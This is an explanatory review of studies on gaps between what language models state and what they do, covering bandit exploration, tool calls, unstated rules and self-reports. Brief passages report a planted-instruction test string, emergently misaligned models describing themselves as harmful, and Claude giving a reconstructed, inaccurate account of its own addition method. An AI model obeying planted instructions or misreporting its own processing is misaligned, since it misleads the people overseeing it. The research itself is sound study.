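| Red | 6 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.49 |
| Green | 3 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 1.76 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.20 | 2.19 | 2.39 |

Red has paid best so far, but the rule chooses blue because a single press is little evidence of how well blue pays. If blue then pays 0.10, its average falls to 0.15 and its score to 1.73. Green's score rises slightly to 1.79, and the rule chooses green next. The formula divides by zero for a button the player has never pressed, which makes its score infinite, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

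Schmied and colleagues told Gemma to write down this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 games of 50 turns. Its calculations were right 87% of the time, but it acted on the correct ones only 21% of the time. It mostly made what the researchers call a greedy choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper gives the share of greedy choices as 58% in one place and 64% in another, and does not make clear whether the 21% is a share of all turns. If it is, Gemma pressed the right button after about 24% of its correct calculations.

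The researchers counted a choice as greedy only when at least one button was still untried. Once a player has tried every button, the highest score among the tried buttons is also the highest overall, so they counted choosing it as right. Most of the gap therefore came from players avoiding untried buttons, not from a general failure to act on the scores.

This also makes the 87% less impressive. While some buttons remain untried, a model can identify the best choice without arithmetic, because an untried button always ranks first. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button first, even if its numbers were wrong.

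In their published example, Gemma had pressed only blue and green. It got both scores wrong but correctly gave the other buttons infinite scores and noted that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. Its action matched its written conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its own scores. One example can't show how common this is, but it would be easy to count how often Gemma wrote the wrong conclusion before pressing the wrong button. If it usually did, the inconsistency is more within its reasoning than between its reasoning and its actions.

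### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma on bandit problems using *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to make choices that earn more reward. After training, both models' payoffs were closer to what they would have earned by always choosing the best button. In games with ten buttons, the smaller model had tried only about 40% of them before training, and this share rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for trying new buttons during training raised it further.

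The paper concludes that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. That may well be true, but its figures for the gap come from the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, and the researchers trained only the smaller models. They showed that training improves choices, but not that a trained model acts more often on its correct calculations.

When the researchers made the untrained 27-billion-parameter model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the algorithm. This fits the idea that the model struggled mainly with untried buttons. The researchers also trained the 2-billion-parameter model to imitate the algorithm's choices, with or without the written calculations, and both versions did about as well as the algorithm. A model can therefore learn to choose much as the rule would without writing out any scores.

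*PaperGuide* repeated the test with three options and smaller models. One model had been trained to draft a plan before searching scientific papers and had no special practice with bandit problems. It still acted on its correct reasoning somewhat more often than the ordinary model did.

That is some evidence that learning to plan can narrow the gap on an unrelated task, but the models reasoned too poorly for a good test. Both identified the best of the three options in fewer than one step in six, less than half the rate expected from random guessing, so many of their calculations must have been unusable or consistently wrong. When the calculations were correct, even the trained model took the right action only half the time, compared with a third for random choice, so neither model followed its own reasoning very reliably.

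### Recognising a problem only when asked

Gemma calculated the scores and chose a button in the same response, but users don't normally ask a model to write down what it knows before it acts. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues measured how much difference asking makes in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026). They collected science questions that have no valid answer and gave 1,000 of them to four older models.

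In one question, a classifier has an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% and a recall of 85% on balanced data, and the task is to calculate its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 put the precision and recall into the formula and answered 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it correctly said that the three figures cannot all be true. With that precision and recall, the accuracy would be about 88%.

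Qwen2.5 72B pointed out the problem in 10.8% of the questions when asked only to answer them. This rose to 40.1% when the prompt told it to mention anything that prevented a valid answer, and to 95% when the prompt asked directly whether the question had an issue. GPT-4's rates under the same three prompts were 34.9%, 48.6% and 88.1%.

Ahn and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a step in which the model decides whether to answer or object. They report that training a model on its own judgements of such questions, together with its answers, made it object much more often. The models resemble the people with goal neglect, who could explain the signs when asked but did not act on them during the task.

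However, the 95% probably overstates how well Qwen recognizes faulty questions. Every question in the test was faulty, so a model that always reported a problem would have scored 100%. Asking whether something is wrong also suggests that something is. A fair test would mix in sound questions and count how often the model reported a problem with those.

### What reasoning before acting changes

If models fail to act on what they can state because they don't reason about it first, reasoning models should have a smaller gap between what they state and what they do. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested this with tools such as search engines and weather services. In one condition, the model only named the tools a task needed. In the other, it carried out the task and could call any tools. Some tasks needed tools, some needed none, and some mixed the two.

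Li and colleagues take the share of tasks where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtract the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that needed tools, the difference was 42.58 points (43.87 minus 1.29) for the ordinary version of Qwen3 235B and 1.96 points (4.31 minus 2.35) for the version that reasons before answering. They conclude that reasoning helps a model turn a correct judgement into the matching tool call.

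The tasks that needed no tools tell a different story. The table converts the published figures into the knowing-doing gap, as a share of correct judgements:

| Model | Right judgement, tools needed | Gap | Right judgement, no tools needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, ordinary | 97% | 45% | 8% | 22% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 96% | 4% | 25% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary | 98% | 11% | 29% | 79% |
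| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 97% | 6% | 45% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 96% | 47% | 41% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 96% | 10% | 68% | 67% |

For both Qwen and Claude, the reasoning version had a smaller gap than the ordinary version on tasks that needed tools and a larger gap on tasks that did not. Qwen's share of correct actions rose from 55% in the ordinary version to 95% in the reasoning version on tasks that needed tools, but fell from 45% to 18% on tasks that did not. A greater tendency to call tools would explain both changes. If reasoning simply helped the model act on its judgement, it should have helped on both kinds of task.

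The ordinary Qwen's 97% on tasks that needed tools is also weak evidence of what it knew. It was right on only 8% of the tasks that needed no tools, so it seems to have named tools for nearly everything. As with the question about the trucks, the model could score well by doing that, without the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

DeepSeek-R1 is another counterexample because it reasons before answering and still had a gap of 47% on tasks that needed tools. Newer models have not closed the gap. On tasks that mixed the two kinds of work, GPT-5.5 correctly judged which tools it needed in 71% of cases, but then used the wrong ones in 81% of those. However, many of these errors are wasteful rather than harmful. The reasoning version of Claude usually called a tool on tasks that needed none, but still answered 96% of them correctly.

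These results suggest that written reasoning helps most when it produces a result that the next step needs. In a chain of logical operators, a model that writes down the result of the first step can look it up for the second instead of guessing. Whether a model calls a tool or presses an untried button depends more on habits from training, and it can write a correct judgement without those habits changing. In the belief-action study, too, a model reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it.

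But Li and colleagues collected the judgements and the actions in separate runs, so a model's earlier judgement was not in its context when it acted. A simple test would be to include that judgement in the task prompt. If the unnecessary tool calls stopped, the model had only failed to recall its judgement, whereas if they continued, something else determined the action even with the judgement available.

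## Rules that language models apply but cannot state

The models in the last two sections stated a rule and then acted against it, but some models give right answers without being able to state the rule. Sherburn and colleagues built ArticulateRules, the dataset with the "lizard" rules, to look for this. Later studies found many right answers without a correctly stated rule, but in some cases the model was probably copying or adapting an example, so it may have had no general rule to state.

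### Classifying, choosing a description and writing one

ArticulateRules has 29 types of rule, such as "contains the word W", "ends with the word W" and "the words are in alphabetical order". A program makes up strings of five words and labels each one True or False by the rule. The model sees a list of labelled strings, along with a note that the pattern is simple and explainable in plain English. It then takes three tests:

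- **Classification.** The model labels a new string. In some strings the program has made one of 15 kinds of adversarial change, such as misspelling the key word, translating it or putting spaces inside it. One kind replaces the string with an instruction to label it True.
- **Multiple choice.** The model picks one of two descriptions, only one of which fits the examples.
- **Free-form description.** The model writes the rule in its own words.

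The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five old OpenAI models. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3. Guessing would score 50% in the first three columns and about 0% in the last.

| Model | Ordinary strings | Altered strings | Choosing a description | Writing a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 96 | 82 | 51 | 0 |
| Babbage | 92 | 73 | 51 | 0 |
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
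| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

GPT-3 labelled nine out of ten altered strings correctly but did no better than chance at recognising the rule. These figures cover only the three types of rule that each model classified best, with 32 problems per type. GPT-3 described the rule correctly in 7 of its 96 problems and GPT-4 in 69 of its 96, though the rules may differ between the two models.

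The labelled examples were still in the prompt when the model wrote its description. GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them, just as a person could without ever having labelled a string. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person could identify even the hardest rule from 16 examples, and the models saw 64.

### A model trained to follow rules it could not state

GPT-3 followed few of the 29 types of rule reliably, so the researchers *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further on chosen examples. They first used 300 ordinary strings and kept ten types of rule for which the model then classified strings perfectly. After another 500 examples with altered strings, it scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten. But when they asked it to write the rules, it got none right in 200 attempts.

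They then trained the model on correct descriptions of nine types of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. It still never correctly described rules of seven types, and it scored 40%, 15% and 5% on the other three. Many of the wrong descriptions were close. For "contains the word 'throw' at least 3 times", the model wrote that the input repeats "throw" and contains "throw".

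Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may simply have added a linear classifier. Before a model picks its next token, its last layer holds a long list of numbers that summarise the text so far. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers True if the total is high enough. If one of the numbers is large whenever "lizard" appears, a large weight on it is enough to label the strings. Training could add these weights to the step that produces "True" or "False" without changing what the model uses to write sentences. The model would then have no version of the rule that it could put into words.

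They did not test this idea. One check would be to train such a classifier on the numbers inside the original GPT-3. If the classifier labelled the altered strings as well as the fine-tuned model did, the idea would at least be possible.

The suggestion also doesn't explain the whole failure. The prompt for the written description contained 32 labelled examples, so the model could have found the rule there without any access to what it had learned in training. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-3 correctly described only 7% of its best rules. The score of zero after fine-tuning may therefore reflect GPT-3's weakness at describing patterns more than how fine-tuning stores a rule.

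It is also uncertain how closely the model followed the simple rules. The researchers repeated the training with one kind of alteration left out, then tested the model on that kind. It scored above 90% on all ten types of rule when the omitted alteration was a planted instruction, on six when it was extra spaces, and on three when it was formatting marks such as asterisks. With formatting marks, it scored 70% on "contains the word W". Some of these errors are understandable, because the examples don't show whether "\*lizard\*" counts as the word "lizard".

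### Asking for the rule without examples

A more recent LessWrong post, *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to give answers without written reasoning, then asked them for the rules in a new conversation without the examples. One task was an invented board game on a four-by-four grid, in which a piece can capture only from certain squares. Both models learned to choose good moves but made up false rules when asked to explain the game. When trained with written reasoning instead, they again learned to play without learning to state the rules.

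The post also shows why a model's correct descriptions should be compared with its guesses before training. In another task, the model had to look up two symbols in a table, add their numbers, and find the colour that matched the total. Nobody told the model to add. It often stated this step correctly after training, but it had guessed addition about as often before.

These failures could partly reflect how narrowly the models learned. Models trained to sort lists often did noticeably worse when asked to insert a number into an already sorted list. Models trained for a long time on chess became worse at explaining anything about chess, so their poor explanations may reflect damaged language ability rather than a specific inability to describe a rule.

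### Stated rules that fit the model's own labels

A model that fails to state the required rule may still correctly state the rule it applies. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested GPT-4 for this. The model was given sets of objects such as "medium blue rectangle", with labels showing which ones counted as "wudsy". For each new set, it had to write the rule and then label the objects. The researchers turned its stated rules into code and compared the code's labels with GPT-4's.

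For the 34 rules that used only "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels matched its own stated rule 96% of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the required one in only 15 cases (44%). For example, one required rule was "if it is a circle, it is blue", which every blue circle satisfies. GPT-4 stated the rule as "rectangle or triangle", which excludes blue circles but still matched 93% of the labels GPT-4 had seen. On a sample of harder rules that compared objects with one another, its labels matched its stated rules 95.5% of the time, but its final rule was never the required one.

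Here GPT-4 mostly followed the rules it stated. A researcher who compared its labels and stated rules only with the answer key would have found accurate labels but incorrect rules, and might have concluded that GPT-4 was following a rule it could not state.

However, GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels, so it could read its own rule while labelling. When Loo and colleagues asked only for labels, it labelled 98.7% of the later objects correctly on the simpler rules. When it also had to state the rule, it got 93.4% right, which is about five times the error rate. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference suggests that GPT-4's unstated method was better than the rules it wrote down.

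### Right answers from similar examples

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect with lists of digits and proposes an explanation. In one problem, the rule changes [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. Given a few examples, a model must either state the rule or transform a new list. With five examples of three-digit lists, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time and transformed the new list correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

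If the two tests used the same problems, Claude must have given a right answer without a right rule in at least 35% of them. But a single answer is easier to get right than a general rule. Suppose a model wrongly infers that the first number in the output is A + C. It still gives the right answer for every list in which A equals B, such as [5, 5, 2].

Li and colleagues tried to rule out a difference in difficulty between the two tests by corrupting one of three examples. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tests, and they concluded that the tests were about equally hard. The drop shows that both tests depend on the examples, but not that they are equally hard, because an easy task can depend on its examples as much as a hard one.

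When GPT-4o answered directly, it transformed 76% of the lists correctly. When it had to state a rule and then apply it, the figure fell to 56%, although it stated the right rule 46% of the time under both prompts. If it had been using the same rule when it answered directly, writing that rule down should not have lowered its accuracy so much.

Li and colleagues propose instead that models rely on nearby examples. They measure the distance between two lists by the largest difference at any position, so [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are at distance 1. The nearby example gives [10, 10, 7], which needs only a small change to become [11, 11, 7]. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on new lists of five digits when the researchers controlled how close the five examples were.

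| Examples | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Within 1 of the new list at every position | 84% |
| Within 1 at some positions but not all | 69% |
| More than 1 away at every position | 49% |
| Chosen at random | 66% |

A solver that had found the general rule should gain little from examples similar to the list it is solving. GPT-4o gained a lot from them, but it still got about half the lists right when every example was very different, so similarity does not fully explain its performance.

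Li and colleagues then took problems that GPT-4o had solved and tested it on other lists with the same examples. With nearby examples, it correctly answered over 90% of the lists closest to the original. Its accuracy fell on lists further from the original, to around 50% over the full range in one version of the task. A model that answers well only near its examples is not following the general rule, so we cannot expect it to state that rule.

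### Stating and acting in an adventure game

In these tests the model gives one answer and stops. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) put the hidden rule inside a text adventure called HERO'S JOURNEY. The player has to buy a weapon, travel to a guardian and defeat it, and the weapon that works depends on the guardian's class and role. In one task, class determines the weapon's size and role determines its colour. If rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon. The player learns the rule from records of earlier adventures. These contain enough information to determine it, but four irrelevant records are mixed in. In four of the eight tasks, the rule instead concerns an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

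The score for acting is the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency of the successful games:

efficiency = (*n* ÷ *t* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options that a player without the rule might have to try, and *t* is the number of attempts the player needed. With five options, a player scores 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, 0.375 on the second, 0.17 on the third and 0 on the fifth.

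To score how well a model could state the rule, Zheng and colleagues showed it the records and asked it to describe the rule in its own words. Another language model gave each description 0 points if it was wrong, 1 if partly right and 2 if right, and the researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. Two human raters agreed with the model's grades about as well as they agreed with each other.

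Across six models and eight tasks, the rank correlation between the scores for stating and acting was 0.54, where 1 means that both scores put the results in the same order. For the seven people who played, it was 0.85. The models' correlation was 0.72 on the weapon tasks and 0.36 on the extra-step tasks, where it could be due to chance. Part of the models' correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both stating and acting. The human figure is not directly comparable, because each model played 20 versions of a task and each person played one.

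### How much guessing and copying explain

Zheng and colleagues highlight a group of results where models acted fairly well while scoring close to zero for stating the rule. But the efficiency formula gives 0 only to a player who finds the right option last. A player who tries the options in random order, without repeating any, will sometimes find the right one early, and averages 0.32 when there are five options. The last column of the table below gives this average for each task.

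| Rule and model | Acting | Stating | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets size, role sets colour (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Class sets size, role sets colour (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Class sets size, but one role overrides it (Gemini 3.1 Flash) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Class decides whether role sets size or colour (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Class and role together set the number of rituals (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

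The last two results are close to what trial and error would produce, so they are not evidence of an applied rule. Gemini's 0.60 is clearly better than random order, but copying from the records could explain it. In that task, the records cover seven of the nine combinations of class and role, and the player faces the other two. A player could pick a record at random from those that share the new guardian's class or role, buy the weapon named there, and try a different weapon if it fails. By calculation, this player would average about 0.63 without knowing how class and role interact.

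Zheng and colleagues found more direct evidence of copying by varying the number of records. In the task where class decides what role controls, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did best with an incomplete set of records and got worse as the set grew. Their scores followed the chance of picking the right weapon at random from those already seen. For example, that chance falls from one in three to one in six if the records include the right weapon and additional records raise the number of weapons from three to six.

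In four other tasks, scores rose until the records were sufficient to determine the rule and then levelled off, as we would expect if the models used the rule. In one of these tasks, class sets size and role sets colour. The right weapon never appears in the records, so copying a whole weapon cannot work. Llama still scored 0.58, so this rule is the study's best candidate for one that a model can largely apply but seldom state.

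The study also found the opposite mismatch, in which models answered correctly but did not always act on the answer. When asked directly which weapon or extra step a guardian required, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than it did in the game, by 0.10 on weapon tasks and 0.27 on extra-step tasks. The game allows further attempts after a mistake, so a model that first tried its direct answer and made no other errors would score at least as well in the game. Qwen3.5-27B also answered better than it acted on weapon tasks, by 0.20, but on extra-step tasks it did better in the game by 0.11, perhaps because it could try again.

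### Artificial grammars

Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether people can apply rules they cannot state. *Implicit learning 50 years on*, by Reber, Batterink and colleagues, traces the term "implicit learning" to a 1967 report by Arthur Reber, who wanted a laboratory version of language learning. In such experiments, people memorise strings of letters from an artificial grammar. The grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and every route through it spells a grammatical string.

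In a simple invented example, a grammar might require T, then any number of S's, then X, then V, so TXV and TSSXV are grammatical and TXSV is not. After memorising some strings, the participants are told that the strings followed rules, and they sort new ones into grammatical and ungrammatical. They usually get 60% to 70% right, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Implicit Learning*, though most cannot state the rules and many say they are guessing.

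That could mean they have learned the grammar unconsciously. But *Synthetic grammar learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) showed that a simpler kind of knowledge may be enough. In the invented grammar, a person who remembers only pairs of neighbouring letters can reject TXSV, because the pair XS never occurs in the strings they studied, but has trouble with SSXV, which contains only familiar pairs but starts with one that never comes first. Perruchet and Pacteau's participants were very poor at judging strings with familiar pairs in the wrong places, though still better than chance. When asked, they recognised the pairs well enough to account for their scores on the usual test.

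*A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* went further by teaching one group only the letter pairs. These people could not have worked out the grammar's higher-level rules, yet their results showed a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of abstract knowledge. The pairs are much like the nearby lists in MIRAGE, because both make it possible to get many answers right without using the rule.

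### Two demands on the verbal test

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two conditions for showing that someone has learned something unconsciously. Under the *information criterion*, the verbal test must cover the information that produced the person's answers. If people sort strings by letter pairs, their failure to describe the grammar shows only that they do not know the grammar. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, the verbal test must detect all the relevant knowledge that the person can report. An open question may miss knowledge that a detailed one would reveal, as Maia and McClelland found with the gambling game.

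Shanks and St. John concluded that no study had convincingly shown unconscious learning, and that people often cannot report the rules because they have learned examples or fragments instead. Some psychologists consider their two conditions for showing it impossible to satisfy. Reber (2013) notes that defining a kind of memory by the absence of awareness requires proving a negative, which has kept the dispute going. Language models raise the same difficulty, since some untried prompt might always draw out the rule. The conditions still help separate stronger evidence from weaker, and using them does not require assuming that models are conscious.

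MIRAGE is weak evidence of unstated rules by the information criterion. It asks models for the general rule, but its results suggest that they often adapt a nearby example instead. A fairer question would be which example the model used and how it changed that example. HERO'S JOURNEY may have a similar problem. Its published prompt asks which item each opponent requires. If the researchers also used that prompt for the extra-step tasks, they asked about the wrong thing.

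Loo and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they compare GPT-4's stated rule with its own labels, whatever the required rule is. Sherburn and colleagues checked for the problem by reviewing hundreds of descriptions by hand, and found none that fitted a model's labels but differed from the expected rule.

ArticulateRules does less well on the sensitivity criterion, because the model must write out the whole rule, and an answer that names the right word but gets one condition wrong scores zero. When the fine-tuned GPT-3 only had to choose between two descriptions, it scored between 60% and 84% on six of the ten types of rule. After training on similar choices for other rules, its average over all ten types rose from 54% to 79%.

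But a test can also overestimate a model's ability to state its rules. On the rules "does not start with the word W" and "does not contain the word W", the same model chose the right description only 8% and 17% of the time, far below chance. It seems to have preferred some kinds of description regardless of the examples, and this preference may partly explain its better scores on other rules. Training the model to choose descriptions could also have taught it to compare them with the examples in the prompt, instead of giving it access to the rule it was already applying.

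One of the clearest remaining cases is the fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rule "contains the word W". It labelled every test string correctly, including the altered ones, so it probably wasn't relying on similarity between strings. Yet it never wrote the rule correctly, and it chose the right description 60% of the time, only slightly more often than by guessing. After training on descriptions of other rules, it still wrote the rule correctly only 5% of the time.

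## Whether a model's account of its rule reports its own processing

The fine-tuned GPT-3 in the last section followed rules that it could not write down. Other models give explanations of how they reached an answer, and some of these are correct. But even a correct explanation may not be based on the process it describes.

Suppose someone picks a quiet flat over a sunny one and says she cares more about quiet. Her explanation is a *report* if the preference that drove her choice also led her to give it, and a *reconstruction* from general knowledge if she is only repeating what people usually want in a flat. Either can be true or false, because someone giving a reconstruction may want what most people want, and someone giving a report may misjudge how strong her preference is.

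*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) counts a model's account as introspection only if it is accurate (*faithfulness*) and caused by the processing it describes (*grounding*). Comparing the account with the model's behaviour measures only faithfulness. To show grounding, researchers have to rule out general knowledge as the source of the account or look inside the model.

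### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

They also traced the calculation with the method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The method builds a more readable approximation of the model and tracks how *features*, patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, strengthen or weaken one another as it produces an answer. The trace showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum as "near 92". The other combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". If the first limits the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. Nothing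 in the trace corresponded to carrying a 1.

An intervention supports the last-digit part. In a journal citation, the model had to add the volume number, 36, to 1959 to get the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

The model's answers could not have exposed the mismatch, because both methods give the right answer to every sum when carried out correctly. Even a mistake might not show which method the model used. Someone who forgot to carry the 1 would answer 85, and so would a system whose estimate of the sum was ten too low. Errors on sums such as 31 plus 52, where there is nothing to carry, would be more informative, but a model that reliably adds two-digit numbers makes very few of them.

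Claude's explanation was probably a reconstruction. Claude learned to write explanations by imitating its training text, which contains many descriptions of carrying. It learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate, and no text describes the resulting method. The explanation is partly right, since Claude seems to use a memorised table of one-digit sums, as people do. The trace could also have missed part of the calculation, because it comes from an approximation and does not show how Claude chooses which earlier tokens to draw on.

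### Arithmetic in other models

Some other models add in a way that looks a little more like the school method. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of internal units for the ones, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and Olmo 2. They tested these groups by running the model on one sum while replacing a group's activity with its activity from another sum. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231 and 773 to 261 + 512. Copying only the ones group's activity from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

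These sums involved no carrying. Baeumel and colleagues then copied the ones activity from 347 + 415, where 7 plus 5 makes 12. If the ones group also passed on the carry, as the ones column does on paper, the answer should have become 582. But the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the carry seems to come from somewhere else in the model.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in addition problems inside Olmo-3-7B. A trained classifier could detect it in the model's internal activity, but attempts to change it mostly failed. On 64 pairs of sums, one method produced the complete predicted answer eight times in the final version of the model, and another method never did. The model may not use the information the classifier detected, or the interventions may have missed where it does.

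Networks of this general type can learn to carry. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small ones only on arithmetic, and most made fewer than ten errors in a million sums. These networks work from left to right. They mark each column as carrying, not carrying, or undecided if its digits add up to 9. They then use the columns further right to determine whether the undecided ones carry.

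*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes another method in Llama 3.1 8B, which represents numbers as positions on circles of different sizes. On a circle with ten positions, moving 6 steps and then 9 more ends at position 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. Other circles have 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100 positions. A single circle can leave the answer ambiguous, but the circles together determine it. This method may be compatible with the digit groups, because the circle with ten positions represents the ones digit. Neither description of Llama matches the procedure people learn at school.

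### People who misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often reconstruct the reasons for their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose on quality, and none mentioned position. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the general finding by saying that participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outside observers tend to offer the same reasons as the people who made the choice. They concluded that both groups rely on shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour.

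The main criticism is that the researchers asked participants for information the participants had never had. A shopper who looks at the stockings from left to right and finds no difference may settle on the last pair. Position then affects the choice only through the order of inspection, and the shopper never considers it as a reason. In Shanks and St. John's terms, the question fails the information criterion. Other critics point out that people describe their thinking more accurately while doing a task than when asked about its causes afterwards.

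The criticism applies less well to Claude's addition, because the researchers asked about the method and Claude described specific steps that the trace did not contain. The comparison with observers applies very well, because anyone who had learned arithmetic at school could have given Claude's explanation without knowing anything about Claude.

### Models that name what training made them do

Researchers can test whether a model's account reports its own processing by giving the model a tendency that nobody could guess and seeing whether it describes that tendency. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of choices, such as always choosing the riskier of two lotteries, but the examples did not describe the tendency. In a new conversation without any examples, they asked the model to describe its approach to such choices, and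 it answered that it was risk-seeking.

Models trained to avoid risk tended to describe themselves as risk-averse. General knowledge about chatbots would not explain this, because it would produce the same self-description however a model was trained. The prompt also contained no choices from which the model could infer the answer, unlike the prompts Sherburn and colleagues used.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that these models must have privileged access to their own internals. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. They point out that training a model to take risks might also have taught it to call itself risk-seeking.

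Later work helps explain this second possibility. Researchers can produce both the risky choices and the matching self-description with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that they add to the model's internal activity. The vector could act as a general push towards risk that affects both the model's decisions and its wording. The description would then share a cause with the behaviour, without the model examining its own choices. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that self-descriptions get worse when a model shows the trained behaviour only after a particular trigger. That fits the idea of a general push, since a push that appears only with the trigger cannot affect a description given without it.

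Experiments on harmful behaviour have had mixed results. Some models fine-tuned into a narrow bad habit become harmful much more broadly. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), such models described themselves as more harmful, and the descriptions shifted back after further training made the models safer. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker and less consistent in those trained on code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also found that a model's self-description can differ from its behaviour, depending on the subject of the fine-tuning.

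### Reporting the weights behind a choice

"Risk-seeking" is a broad label that a model might hit on for many reasons. Plunkett and colleagues therefore tested whether models could report something much more specific. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. The decision-maker always takes the option with the higher score:

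score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *w* is a weight, and each *x* is the option's value on that attribute, usually converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −50, and two flats are otherwise equal. A flat that scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area gets 72 − 40 = 32 points. A flat that scores 0.4 for height and 0.1 for area gets 32 − 5 = 27, so Macbeth chooses the first flat.

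The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights. They then used 50 new choices per decision-maker to estimate the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

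| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model's choices and the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights in its choices and the weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights in its choices and those reported by the original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights in its choices and its reports after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common knowledge. Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so knowing what people usually like in a flat does not help. The third row shows that the original models, which had the same general knowledge, could say almost nothing about the new preferences. The models with the new preferences also could not work out the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were in other conversations.

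For the last row, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the decision-makers as practice and tested them on the other half, so the improvement did not come from memorising the answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting such weights is about 0.80.

The correlations do not show how precise the reports are. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, reports that correctly gave only whether each attribute counted for or against an option would reach a correlation of 0.87. Reports of direction alone would reach 0.54 if they were right 81% of the time, and 0.74 if they were right 93% of the time. The models' reports may have contained more information than direction, but the correlations could be this high without it.

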